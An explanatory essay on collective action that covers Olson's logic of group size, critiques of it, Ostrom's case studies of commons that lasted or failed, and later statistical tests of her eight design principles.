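The argument so far has taken the number of members as fixed, but whether a group wants to grow or shrink depends on its goal. Firms trying to keep up a price form what Olson called an exclusive group. They can sell only so much at that price, so each firm's sales reduce what the others can sell, and each would gain if a rival left the market. When the same firms lobby for lower taxes, they form an inclusive group. They welcome newcomers, who take little or nothing from the others' benefit and may help to pay for the lobbying.

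An exclusive group is much more vulnerable to a single holdout. Suppose five equal firms can together sell 1,000 units at a price of 10 or 800 at a price of 14, and ignore their costs. Without an agreement, each sells 200 units and takes in 2,000. If each cuts back to 160, each takes in 2,240. Now suppose one firm refuses to cut back while the other four keep the price at 14.

| | Holdout sells | Holdout's revenue | Each other firm sells | Each other firm's revenue |
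|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five cut back | – | – | 160 | 2,240 |
| One stays at 200 | 200 | 2,800 | 150 | 2,100 |
| One expands to 400 | 400 | 5,600 | 100 | 1,400 |

In the last case the four cooperating firms would be better off with no agreement at all. An exclusive group therefore often needs every member to take part, so each one can demand most of the gain in return for joining. Because all of them can do this, the bargaining may fail. The danger is smaller if the holdout's costs rise steeply as it expands. In an inclusive group, a firm that refuses to help pay for a lobby leaves the others with a larger bill but doesn't reduce their benefit.

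Olson used these ideas to explain why so many lobbies represented business. An index of American lobbies from the late 1940s listed 1,247 organisations, of which 825 represented business. Most industries contained few firms, and many of their trade associations had fewer than 20 members. Small numbers are only part of the explanation, because firms also have more money than most groups and more at stake in particular laws. Business as a whole is a latent group, and its general associations had to rely on a few giant companies. About 5% of the National Association of Manufacturers' members contributed about half its money.

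### Marx and class action

Karl Marx expected workers to recognize their common interest in overthrowing capitalism and then to act on it. Critics such as the sociologist C. Wright Mills took widespread political indifference as evidence that Marx had overestimated how rational people are. Olson argued instead that, on Marx's own premises, rational and selfish workers would be indifferent. A workers' government would benefit a worker whether or not he had risked his life for it, and his own part in a revolution would almost certainly not decide the outcome, so he would stay at home. The same reasoning applies to a capitalist asked to make sacrifices for other capitalists.

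Olson accepted that Marx might have had an emotional loyalty to class in mind, but thought this unlikely because Marx put so much weight on self-interest. He added that small, disciplined groups had carried out the successful Marxist revolutions, as Lenin had recommended.

Olson argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, but this does not mean that a class cannot act together. Marx and Engels expected workers to organise first in trade unions, and by Olson's account unions can begin in small workplaces, join together and penalise strikebreakers. Marx's theory needed an explanation like this, because a common interest in revolution could not explain why workers would act together.

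### The dispute over group size

Olson claimed that larger groups fall further short of the amount of a collective good that would be best for them, and that they are less likely to get any of it at all. Whether the two claims are true or false together depends on what happens to existing members when others join.

In the example with a value of 40√*T*, the total gain is fixed, so each new member leaves a smaller share for the rest. Suppose instead that every member gains 4√*T* however many others there are. Each member then wants 1 unit, and the group gets 1 unit whatever its size. The best amount is 100 units for ten members and 10,000 for a hundred, so the larger group falls much further short of its best level.

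Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, examined cases in which the total amount provided can rise as the group grows. If others provide one more unit, a member may cut their own contribution by less than one unit, partly because the extra unit leaves them with more money to spend. If members respond this way and the good does not diminish with use, each gives less as the group grows, but the group provides more in total.

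Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *Paradox of group size*, were harsher, calling the size argument "either tautological or wrong". They thought the most important issue was whether more people can enjoy a good without adding to its cost. If so, a larger group is more likely to include a few people with enough money and interest to pay for it. *Review of The Logic of Collective Action* quotes a later book in which Marwell and Oliver traced the dilemma to the high cost of public goods relative to what individuals have and want, rather than to the number who share them.

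The charge of tautology has some force. If a latent group is defined as one in which no contribution makes a noticeable difference, it follows almost by definition that its members see no point in contributing. Olson recognised this danger and, to avoid it, made the empirical assumption that the goods large groups want cost more than any one member would gain from them. This makes the claim testable, but it also shifts much of the explanation from group size to cost, which is close to what Marwell and Oliver proposed.

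Olson's prediction does better when a good suffers from even mild crowding. Suppose each member enjoys *T* divided by *n*^0.1, where *T* is the amount bought and *n* is the number of members. Even with a million members, each still enjoys about a quarter of *T*. But the dilution also weakens each member's reason to buy, so *T* falls from 1 unit to about 0.25, and each member enjoys only about 0.06. This amount approaches zero as the group grows without limit. Chamberlin's result is therefore safest for goods that do not diminish with use, which excludes fisheries and pastures.

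Laboratory evidence also counts against the idea that larger numbers alone reduce cooperation. *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (1991) reported experiments with groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 people, whose results contradicted the common view that larger groups are worse at providing public goods. Earlier experiments had found that cooperation suffers when an increase in group size lowers each person's return from the good, but had found no effect of group size by itself.

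In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Esteban and Ray (2001) considered groups that compete for a prize, such as government spending. A group's chance of winning equals its share of the groups' total effort. Suppose groups of 10 and 100 people compete for 1,000 in cash, which the winners will divide equally. Each member of the larger group stands to gain a tenth as much as a member of the smaller one. But if the two groups work the same total hours, each member of the larger group also works a tenth as long. When the burden of another hour rises in proportion to the hours already worked, that hour is a tenth as burdensome for them. The two effects cancel, and the groups are equally likely to win. If the burden rises faster than that, the larger group is more likely to win, even though the prize is entirely private.

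Their general condition is that larger groups are more likely to win if two numbers add up to more than 1. The first is the elasticity of marginal cost, which is the percentage by which the cost of further effort rises when effort rises by 1%. The second is the fraction of a member's benefit that does not shrink as the group grows.

If the cost of further effort rises by 0.5% for each 1% of added effort, for example, larger groups do better once more than half of a member's benefit does not shrink as the group grows. Olson's result holds when the prize is wholly private and the cost of further effort never rises, as when a group can borrow as much as it wants at a constant rate of interest. Esteban and Ray think rising costs are more common, especially among poorer people, who tend to give time instead of money.

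When groups compete for a wholly private prize, each member of a larger group expects a smaller payoff, even if the group is more likely to win. Members may therefore prefer to keep their group small.

The model also assumes that the first moment of effort costs nothing, so everyone contributes a little, even in a group of a million. Taking part usually has a fixed cost, such as the fare to a rally or the time needed to understand the issue. A member will give nothing if that cost exceeds what their small contribution could bring them, however slowly the cost of further effort rises.

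## Commons that lasted and commons that failed

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) accepted Hardin's model for people who cannot change the rules. She objected to Hardin and his followers applying it to people who can, and then concluding that someone else had to change the rules for them. Whether a particular group can change its own rules is a question of fact, so most of the book consists of cases.

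### Two remedies, each called the only one

By the 1980s, writers on natural resources generally prescribed either government control or private property, and people in both camps called their remedy the only way. Ostrom examined government control with her game of two herders. Each herder gets 10 if both limit their grazing and 0 if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder gets 11 and the other gets −1.

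An agency that always catches overgrazing and fines it 2 solves the problem, because restraint then pays more whatever the other herder does.

If the agency is wrong 30% of the time, it misses 30% of the overgrazers and fines 30% of the herders who held back. On average, overgrazing then costs 1.4 in fines and restraint costs 0.6. A herder whose neighbour holds back gets 9.6 by overgrazing and 9.4 by holding back. If the neighbour overgrazes, the figures are −1.4 and −1.6. Both herders therefore overgraze and end up with −1.4 each, which is worse than having no agency. With these payoffs, the agency has to be right more than 75% of the time to deter overgrazing. A heavier fine would lower that threshold, but herders fined by mistake would also pay more.

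Private property has different weaknesses. If rain falls on one half of a meadow this year and on the other half next year, dividing the meadow leaves one owner short of grass each year. Herders who share the whole meadow spread that risk without needing a market in fodder. Nobody can fence off a moving shoal of fish, and even fishers with private rights to a certain catch still share the stock.

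The herders could instead write their own contract and pay someone to enforce it. Either herder can refuse bad terms without ending up worse off, and both gain if each one's share of the enforcement cost is below 10. They also know the meadow and can see each other's animals, so they need less outside information than an agency does. Ostrom did not think this would always work, because herders can misjudge a pasture and enforcers can break their promises.

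### Choosing the cases

Ostrom's colleagues at Indiana University collected references to nearly 1,000 studies of shared resources, and later to almost 5,000. The studies came from disciplines that rarely cited each other. Her team looked for those based on long fieldwork that recorded the resource, its users, their rules and the results.

For the book, Ostrom chose renewable but scarce resources. Each lay within one country and had 50 to 15,000 users who depended on it heavily. She said the cases were not a random sample, and compared herself to a biologist who studies a process in whichever organism shows it most clearly.

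### Pasture in Törbel

Törbel is a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people. Families owned their fields and gardens privately but held the high summer pasture in common. A 1517 rule barred citizens from sending more cows up the mountain than they could feed over the winter. Winter hay came largely from a family's own land, so the rule tied each family's use of the common pasture to how much hay it could grow.

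The rule also took little effort to enforce. Herdsmen looked after all the cows together, and the villagers counted the animals at the start of the season because the count decided each family's share of the summer's cheese. A local official fined anyone who sent too many cows and kept half of the fine. Cattle owners met every year to elect officials and set policy, and they generally owed work on the pasture in proportion to the number of cows they sent. Buying land in the village did not give an outsider grazing rights.

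The anthropologist Robert Netting reported in the 1970s that the village still enforced the winter rule, more than 450 years after adopting it. He rejected the idea that common ownership was a relic, because the same families had used private property for centuries and knew its advantages. The land they held in common had a low yield per acre that varied from year to year, and it was useful only in large tracts.

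However, late marriage and emigration also helped the grazing rule work by holding down the number of people who needed the land. Overuse occasionally occurred elsewhere in the Swiss Alps, and one cause was several villages sharing a pasture without common rules.

### Water in Valencia

In 1435, 84 farmers who drew water from two canals near Valencia, Spain, met in a monastery to approve written rules. Some of the region's irrigation rules were already more than two centuries old. In a normal dry season, water passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. A farmer may take as much as his crops need if he wastes none. If his gate is shut when the water arrives, he has to wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops that most need water get it first.

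A farmer waiting for his turn to take water works near the canal, where he can watch both the farmers ahead of him and the ditch-riders, whom the farmers pay to patrol it. The ditch-riders answer to a syndic, an official whom the farmers elect and who must farm land on the canal. Anyone can bring a complaint to the water court, which meets every Thursday outside the cathedral. The syndics of seven canals hear the case in public, without lawyers, and the syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision.

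The best figures on compliance come from the fifteenth-century fine books of Castellón, a Spanish irrigation system with nearly the same structure. Officials there imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 irrigators each had 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in all, against about 200 recorded thefts, a rate of 0.8%. Guards must have missed some thefts, but even if the true number were four times the recorded one, the rate would be only 3.2%.

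The usual fine was a few pennies, while stolen water could save a whole season's crop, so fear of the fine cannot explain why so many farmers obeyed. Detection was likely, since about a third of them had some encounter with a guard each year, and being caught was humiliating. Ostrom thought a light fine also avoided embittering a farmer who usually kept the rules but had broken one in desperation.

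### Fishing sites at Alanya

The fishery at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, is a much younger case. About 100 fishers worked there in small boats, and in the early 1970s they were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best spots. Members of the local cooperative began to experiment with a rotation and took more than a decade to arrive at the rules that the researcher Fikret Berkes described in 1986.

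Each September, the fishers listed everyone with a licence and every usable site. The sites were far enough apart that one boat's nets did not block the fish from reaching the next. The fishers then drew lots for starting sites. Each boat moved one site east every day until January, then one site west every day until May, so that everyone had an equal chance at the migrating fish.

The fishers guarded the sites themselves, so nobody had to pay for guards. A fisher whose turn it was at a good site was sure to be there early in the morning and would find any intruder. The others would back him because they wanted the same protection on their own turns. The few breaches were minor enough for the fishers to settle in the coffeehouse. The state played a small but useful part. National law gave cooperatives authority over local arrangements, and each year the fishers deposited their signed list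 with the mayor and the local police.

### The pumping race in California

Los Angeles stands over several groundwater basins, which are layers of sand and gravel that hold water. In 1985, pumping an acre-foot of this water, enough to cover an acre one foot deep, cost about $134, while the same amount of imported water cost $240. The basins were worth even more as storage. Replacing the storage in one of them, West Basin, with water towers would have cost about $3 billion. But if users pump out more water than rain and rivers replace, the gravel can compact and hold less, and seawater seeps in near the coast.

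California law made it risky to pump less groundwater. Owners of land above a basin had the first claim to water for use on that land, while cities and water companies that supplied it elsewhere were entitled only to any surplus. But a city that openly took more than the surplus for five years gained a right superior to the landowners'. A landowner who sued while there was still a surplus would pay for the case and win nothing, and one who waited too long could lose the right altogether. No one knew whether there was a surplus, because no one had measured how much water a basin gained or how much all its users were taking. Lawyers told their clients to pump what they needed and defend it later.

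Users of the inland Raymond Basin were the first to stop the pumping race. The city of Pasadena pumped as much there as the other 30 users combined. This made the basin close to what Olson called a privileged group, in which one member gains enough to provide some of the good alone. From 1914 to 1923, Pasadena put floodwater back into the basin, which benefited everyone who pumped from it. By the 1930s the city was no longer willing to act alone for the others' benefit. It proposed voluntary cuts, failed to get them, and sued in 1937.

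The court asked the state's water engineers to study the basin, which took until 1943 and cost about $53,000. They estimated that users could take 21,900 acre-feet a year without running the basin down, an amount called the safe yield, and found that pumping exceeded it by at least a third.

The lawsuit also meant that if negotiations failed, a judge would decide who had to cut back, instead of everyone continuing to pump. Nobody could be sure how the judge would rule. Ostrom illustrated the choice with rounded numbers, assuming that total pumping had to fall from 30,000 to 22,000 acre-feet.

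| | Landowners | Cities and water companies |
|---|---|---|
| Before any cut | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Judge favours the landowners | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge favours the cities and companies | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| Everyone cuts by the same proportion | 8,800 | 13,200 |

If the two rulings were equally likely, the landowners could expect 8,000 acre-feet on average and the cities and companies 14,000. The proportional cut gave each side an amount within 800 acre-feet of its average, without the risk or cost of a long trial. Within a year, all but one of the 32 parties had agreed to it. The judge made the agreement binding on everyone in 1944, and the one company that had refused appealed and lost. Each user now had a fixed share that it could lease or sell, and a state agency served as watermaster, recording what everyone pumped.

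West Basin was a harder case, with about 500 users and no dominant one, although 19 of them took about 85% of the water. Users near the sea would also lose their wells long before those inland, many of whom thought the salt was only a coastal problem. In 1943, nine coastal cities arranged a joint study with the United States Geological Survey and the county's flood control agency. The study found no natural barrier to stop the seawater. The users then formed an association, which circulated technical findings and kept its minutes open to all members. Three users sued in 1945.

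The court's engineers reported a safe yield of only 30,000 acre-feet, when pumping was approaching 90,000. Even supporters of a shared cut thought a reduction of two-thirds was impossible. The association's own engineers judged that users could manage a cut of 25% to 30%, and its committee drafted a contract on that basis. The contract bound nobody until the holders of 80% of the water rights had signed, so a company could sign without fear of being the only one to cut back. By November 1954, holders of 82.5% had signed.

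This clause protected those who signed but did not stop others from free riding on them. The city of Hawthorne refused to sign and increased its pumping. It saved at least $100,000 while its neighbours paid for imported water. Neither envoys nor a seat for its mayor on the association's executive committee persuaded the city. Hawthorne cut back only after a 1961 court judgment bound all users and the city lost its appeal.

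Users in the neighbouring Central Basin learned from West Basin's experience. They hired engineers and agreed on the outline of a deal before going to court in 1962, and they had an interim agreement ten months later. The litigation cost about $450,000, compared with roughly $3 million in West Basin.

The cuts were not enough to save the basins, because the rights in West Basin still came to twice the safe yield. The users therefore helped write a state law allowing them to create a water replenishment district, and voters approved one in 1959. The district taxes each acre-foot pumped and uses the money to buy water to refill the basins. Some of this water goes down wells along the coast and forms a freshwater barrier against the sea. The district buys water and services from other public bodies instead of running everything itself. This is an example of polycentric governance, in which many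 partly independent authorities make rules at several levels.

Compliance was very high. Every user receives an annual report showing what all the others pumped. When the Moneta Water Company repeatedly took more than its share, the watermaster devoted several pages of a report to its conduct, and the company soon began to comply. Ostrom found that in 1985, water under this system cost between a quarter and a third of the estimated cost of replacing all the groundwater with imported supplies in each of the three basins.

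None of this could have happened without public institutions. Courts ordered the studies, turned agreements into binding judgments and imposed them on holdouts. The state supplied the engineers and the watermaster, paid a third of the monitoring costs and let local people set up a new public body with the power to tax. The users themselves decided how large the cuts would be and how to divide them. This is strong evidence that people in a pumping race can negotiate their way out, at least when they can go to a working court if persuasion fails.

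### Two failures

Water users in the Mojave region of San Bernardino County were subject to the same California laws as users in West Basin and Central Basin, and they hired a lawyer who had worked on those basins' cases. In 1966, the Mojave Water Agency asked a court to settle water rights for the whole region. The area contained 15 groundwater basins, some connected and some not, but the agency treated it as a single basin with a single shortage. According to a 1964 state report, two of the largest sub-basins were not overdrawn.

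The agency negotiated mainly with large users, and nobody formed an association like those where people elsewhere could argue about the facts. Small users fought large ones, and supporters of development fought its opponents. After several recall elections, the agency suspended the case in 1974. Pumping was still unrestricted when Ostrom wrote. The users lacked a common picture of the problem and institutions that matched the separate basins. The region was also much larger than the successful ones, so its failure cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

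The second commons that failed, a fishery in the Sri Lankan village of Mawelle, had good rules at first. Fishers caught anchovies with half-mile nets hauled in from the beach, which had room for only two nets at a time. An elaborate rotation gave every net its turn at the best place at dawn. During two years in the village, the researcher Paul Alexander never saw a dispute over the order, although violence over other matters was common.

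The rotation shared out the fish but did not limit the number of nets. Each net had eight owners. With 20 nets, a fisher with one share received 1/160 of the catch, and two sons who inherited it would get 1/320 each. If one son inherited the whole share and the other joined in building a twenty-first net, each would get 1/168. The family would gain, and every other owner's share would fall slightly. A 1933 law limited the nets to those already in use, of which the government had registered 32, but officials did not enforce the limit. By 1945 there were 71 nets.

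Most fishers wanted the limit and petitioned for it repeatedly. Officials finally accepted a cap of 77 nets in 1946, which slowed the growth but did not stop it. In the 1960s, two faction leaders used their political connections to register 24 more. The other fishers tried to shut the new nets out by restarting the rotation before their turn came, which led to a brawl at sea. Police then stayed in the village for weeks to make sure the new nets got their place. By 1966, 108 nets were registered, though 20 to 30 would have been enough. The villagers understood what was happening but could not keep newcomers out, because the government had taken over that decision and then gave way to people with influence.

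Government management also failed in some places where it was the official remedy. Planners of one large irrigation scheme in Sri Lanka expected farmers to use 7.5 to 8.3 feet of water a year on their rice fields. Actual use in the country's major schemes was 12 to 15 feet, because farmers had little reason to save water that cost them almost nothing. On one of these schemes, Gal Oya, a later project sent organisers to work with farmers on small practical problems before asking them to form an organisation. Farmers began to take turns with the water and repair channels together, and over 70% of the officials involved thought their relations with the farmers had improved. Outsiders can therefore help people start governing a resource, even after years of distrust.

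### Did the selection decide the result?

One objection is that Ostrom chose Törbel and Valencia because they had lasted. Without a comparison with commons that failed, these cases cannot show that their rules helped them last. Many communities may have tried similar rules and failed without leaving records. Ostrom conceded part of this, writing that the long-lived cases showed that self-government was feasible, but not that it was likely.

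Ostrom drew her eight design principles from features shared by the rules of the long-lasting commons, so those cases were bound to fit. The failures in her book provide a partial test, because the principles would be less convincing if the failures fit them too, and they mostly did not. None of the eight held at two badly overcrowded Turkish fisheries, Bodrum and the Bay of Izmir, and only one held at Kirindi Oya, a Sri Lankan irrigation scheme. But Ostrom chose the failures as well, and they differed from the successes in other ways. Bodrum and Izmir had several groups of fishers with conflicting interests, which could have made good rules harder to adopt and also caused the overcrowding directly.

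Evidence from cases that Ostrom did not select is therefore more persuasive. *Governing the Commons for two decades* (Berge and van Laerhoven, 2011) reported that later research had largely confirmed the principles, but stressed that successful commons only tend to follow them and that few follow all of them completely. This makes it less likely that the pattern came from her choice of cases. It does not show what proportion of communities succeed, because that would require a count that included unrecorded attempts.

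## Ostrom's eight design principles and later tests

Ostrom first looked for particular rules that long-lasting commons shared, and she did not find any. Grazing rights in the Swiss mountains passed to individual men, Japanese villages gave rights in their mountain commons to households, and in eastern Spain a farmer's right to water usually came with the land. In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she recalled weeks of reading cases and redoing statistics before she gave up on specific rules and looked for broader regularities. These became her eight design principles:

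1. The resource and the group entitled to use it have clear boundaries.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users receive is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and they are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
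6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. Governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, several layers of organisation share the work of governing.

Ostrom called the list speculative in 1990 and would not yet claim that the principles were necessary. She argued that they give users an incentive to keep following the rules and to monitor whether others do.

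### Boundaries, fit and participation

People have little reason to limit their own use of a resource if strangers can take whatever they leave. At worst the strangers will destroy the resource, and a user who expects that may as well take everything now. Ostrom described this using the discount rate, which measures how much less people value future benefits than present ones. As it approaches 100%, next year's harvest counts for almost nothing, and the users' situation is close to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. A boundary reduces this danger and lets users know whose cooperation they need.

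Closing the boundary is not enough to prevent overuse. The nine herders in the grazing model lost 64% of the pasture's possible value without any newcomers. A boundary also does nothing if people don't know about it. In one farming community beside the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala, almost 80% of the farmers surveyed knew nothing about the reserve or its limits, although official maps and tourist brochures showed both clearly.

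Some critics thought the first principle too rigid for herding peoples, who move with the rain. In the Sahel, neighbouring groups share overlapping zones and negotiate access to other areas when they need it. But each group has priority in its home territory, and outsiders use that land only seasonally or infrequently. The order of people's claims to a pasture is fairly clear even though its edge is vague, and the incentive argument depends mainly on those claims.

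Once a group has settled who may use a resource, it needs limits on use that suit local conditions. Alicante, in eastern Spain, has a dam, so its farmers can know how much water is stored and buy it by the hour at auction. Farmers in neighbouring systems without storage cannot know how much water an hour will deliver, so water is tied to land and they take turns using it.

The other half of the second principle concerns fairness between what members contribute and what they receive. In the northern Philippines, nine irrigation societies share a dam made of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock. The river destroys it every year, in some years three or four times, and members rebuild it by hand. In 1980, the average working member owed about 39 days of unpaid labour and missed about two of them. The three societies that supplied 48% of the labour and materials received 55% of the water, the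 next three supplied 30% and received 25%, and the last three supplied 22% and received 20%.

Robert Siy showed that moving some water to the lower fields would have raised the total harvest. But the societies that received it might then have owed more labour than they could supply. When Siy surveyed the members about their main irrigation problems, none complained about how the water was divided. Hundreds of people were willing to rebuild a dam in a dangerous river under this system, even though an engineer would call it inefficient. Where some users contribute little and gain a lot, the others tend to decide that the rules are unfair and stop following them.

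Participation helps people make rules like these. In the Dhulikhel forest in Nepal, the municipality banned all harvesting, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always gathered for animal bedding and firewood. Compliance was very low, and the forest came under heavy pressure. Users who have a say in the rules can correct such a mistake easily because they see its effects first. They can also drop rules that nobody could enforce.

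However, having a say in the rules does not explain why people follow them. People can easily promise restraint before they are tempted, and most people living under a centuries-old rule had no part in agreeing to it.

### Monitoring and graduated sanctions

Many users are willing to follow a rule as long as most others do. Ostrom called this "quasi-voluntary compliance", a term she borrowed from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who used it for taxpayers. Taxpayers choose to pay, but only because they believe that others are paying too and that the state will catch many of those who don't.

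Monitoring makes this kind of cooperation safe. Suppose each of 100 farmers will keep to a watering rota as long as at least 90 of them do, and 95 actually do. Those 95 carry on if they can see this, but they all stop if they wrongly believe that only 80 comply.

But monitoring takes time, and users can free ride on it too. Long-lasting commons reduced the effort by making monitoring a by-product of ordinary work. Irrigators in Valencia, for example, watched one another while they waited beside the canal for their turn. The Philippine societies divide their dam into sections, one for each work team, so every team can see how fast the others are building. They also pay their officials with plots at the far end of the canals, so the officials have a personal reason to make sure water gets there.

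Ostrom identified another benefit of monitoring that earlier theorists had missed. A farmer who checks on his neighbours and finds nobody breaking the rules learns that he can keep following them without being exploited. Models of repeated games usually assume that players get this information without effort, but on a real canal somebody has to go and check.

Monitors can be lazy or corrupt, so it also matters whom they answer to. At Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the forest guards, and the users did not supervise them. In the nearby Jyalachitti forest, each household contributed to the wages of two guards, and the users oversaw their work. Jyalachitti grew back considerably while Dhulikhel deteriorated, though the two forests also differed on several other design principles.

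The penalties surprised Ostrom. She had spent 15 years studying police departments, and the economics of crime taught that a penalty should outweigh the gain from an offence. If *g* is the gain, *p* the chance of being caught and *f* the fine, obeying the rule pays when

*p* × *f* > *g*.

If stealing water is worth 100 and guards catch a quarter of the thieves, the fine must exceed 400 to deter theft. If they catch half, a fine above 200 is enough. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) treats an inequality of this kind as the theoretical basis for graduated sanctions, because more frequent monitoring allows lighter penalties.

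This explains light fines, but not fines as light as Ostrom found. In many commons the first penalty was too small to affect the calculation, and the inequality doesn't explain why penalties rise with repeated offences. Ostrom thought a first penalty works mainly as information. The offender learns that other people noticed, and can infer that they would notice anyone else doing the same. A heavy fine would add little to that information. Penalties increase for persistent offenders, in some places as far as banishment.

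Ostrom saw one such penalty in a Nepalese village, where a cow stood in an enclosure in the middle of the settlement and everybody knew whose it was. If a member of the irrigation system ignored a spoken warning, three other members could agree to take one of his cows. The village council distributed its milk until he paid a modest fee.

How much rule-breaking a group can tolerate depends on the damage each breach does. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka took wood illegally, and nearly everyone knew it. Inspectors kept quiet because they believed the hardship was temporary, and the commons survived. In Shiwa, another Japanese village, a single break in a dike during a severe drought could have ruined other farmers. The guards were also tempted to break the dikes, so all the adult men patrolled together every night. Many game-theoretic models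 assume that one breach sets off permanent retaliation by everyone, which Ostrom never saw in the field.

### Disputes, governments and layers of organisation

Even a simple rule needs interpretation. If each household must send one person for one day to clean the canal, may it send a child, or a man of 75? Do four hours count as a day? A household that sends its strongest worker will feel cheated when the neighbours send a grandfather, and it may do the same next year. Eventually nobody strong enough to lift the silt turns up. A cheap and quick way to settle such questions prevents this and lets people who were ill make up the work they missed.

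Without a way to resolve conflicts, disputes can become too serious for a community to contain. In the 1990s, people from outside the traditional fishing communities at Chilika Lake in India began to compete for the fishery. By 1999 the conflict had led to the shooting of four community members.

Local decisions also have to hold up when opponents appeal to the government. Suppose most of a fishing village votes to ban a type of net. If officials believe that only they can make rules, the villagers who lost the vote can get them to overturn the ban. The village can then rely only on rules that everyone accepts, which makes it slow to adapt. Recognizing the village's right to make its own rules lets the majority's decision stand and requires little of the government.

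The eighth principle concerns problems of different sizes. Farmers on one small channel can agree on their own turns, but they cannot decide for everyone when to rebuild a dam. In the Philippine federation, a board of the societies' heads makes that decision, while each society runs its own finances and supplies its own workers and food.

The principles depend on one another. A guard cannot enforce a boundary that nobody has defined. Users who cannot change a bad rule have little reason to report a neighbour who breaks it. A fine from a guard they don't trust will look like extortion. Without a trusted way to settle disputes, each user has to judge alone whether the others are cheating, and begins to lose the confidence that monitoring provided.

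### The review of 91 studies

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) assessed 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. Two people scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive), and the review used the lower score when they disagreed. The average was 3.73. Nine mainly theoretical papers averaged only 2.33, so much of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork.

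For a closer test, they took 77 cases from the more detailed studies. They recorded whether each community had managed its resource successfully over the long term or had clearly failed, and whether each principle was present. They left a blank where the evidence was missing or ambiguous. Three principles each contained two separate ideas, so they split those and tested eleven conditions. For each condition, the table gives the number of successes among the cases that had it and among those that lacked it.

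| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules suited to local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Participation in changing the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Active monitors | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
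| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap local dispute resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Recognition of the right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every condition was associated with success, and the association was statistically significant at the 5% level for all but nested layers of governance. The association was strongest for proportional benefits, followed by rules suited to local conditions and accountable monitors. About three-quarters of the commons with monitors of some kind succeeded, as did almost all of those whose monitors were accountable to the users.

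The same figures show that no single condition guaranteed success, because every row includes commons that had the condition and failed. Every row but one also includes commons that succeeded without the condition. The exception is rules suited to local conditions, but only five cases lacked such rules.

The scores give little sign that admirers of Ostrom saw her principles wherever a commons was doing well. The 31 studies that never mentioned the principles were slightly more favourable than the 60 that did, averaging 3.97 against 3.60. Missing data is a bigger worry. Only 22 cases had usable information on proportionality, and if fieldworkers mostly describe it when it seems to explain the outcome, the association between proportionality and success will look stronger than it is.

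The condition of a resource can also affect how people manage it. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 community forests in India that found worse forest where there was a guard, apparently because villages hired guards when their forests were already in poor condition. Another Indian study found that villages that employed a guard for more months of the year had better forests. A simple table of successes and failures cannot separate the effect of guards on forests from the effect of forest condition on hiring.

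Their revised list keeps the split in the first two principles but now divides monitoring into watching the users and watching the resource. The counts in the table show how much it matters whom monitors answer to, but they do not test this new division. Individual cases do support it. Among four oyster fisheries in the United States, for example, the two that assessed their stocks seemed more sustainable.

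### Which combinations go with success

Testing the conditions one at a time cannot show whether they work together, as Ostrom claimed. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, re-examined 69 of the same cases, covering irrigation, fisheries and forests. Their stricter definition of success required a resource in good condition and no serious conflict or distrust. Successful commons had on average 8.7 of the eleven conditions, and unsuccessful ones had 4.3.

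They used qualitative comparative analysis to find out which combinations mattered. This method sorts cases by the exact set of conditions each one has and looks for the sets that accompany success. It needs complete information, which only 27 of the cases had. The analysis found four combinations, each with nine or ten conditions. Most included clear resource boundaries, proportional benefits, accountable monitors and dispute resolution. Some substitution was possible among the other conditions. For example, one combination did not include participation in rule-making, and another did not include graduated sanctions.

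These exact combinations deserve little weight. Eleven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 2,048 ways, so 27 cases can cover at most 27. Baggio and colleagues checked their results by filling every gap in the data first with "absent" and then with "present", and the particular combinations proved unreliable. Their finding that a fishery needs all eleven conditions is especially weak, because most fishery cases lacked information about accountable monitors and graduated sanctions.

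Two broader results held up better. Commons with more than eight of the conditions were much more likely to succeed. In all three kinds of resource, successful and failed commons differed most clearly in whether rules suited the place and whether benefits matched contributions. Graduated sanctions came next, though they had looked less important in the 2010 table, possibly because that review did not count conflict and distrust against a commons.

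The comparison also suggests that some principles matter more for some resources than for others. Fish move, and boats may range over a large area of sea where they are hard to watch, so a fishery depends heavily on controlling who may fish at all. Monitoring is more practical in forests and irrigation systems, because trees stay where they are and canal water follows a known path, and Baggio and colleagues found that it mattered more there.

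### More recent evidence

*Achieving long-term success in irrigation commons* looks at several outcomes separately, including whether farmers at the far end of a canal get enough water, whether they get a fair share and whether the system persists. Penalties and frequently used dispute-resolution arenas were associated with a fairer share for the farmers at the far end. Users' belief that the rules were fair was among the best predictors of persistence. A wide gap between rich and poor members was associated with worse outcomes.

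Most of this fits Ostrom's list. Surprisingly, help from governments and non-governmental organisations had some of the strongest associations with success, although her seventh principle requires only that governments leave users' rules alone. Communities may need more from outsiders than tolerance, as the California water users did when they relied on courts and state engineers. But agencies may also prefer to help systems that already work, and the associations cannot show which explanation is right.

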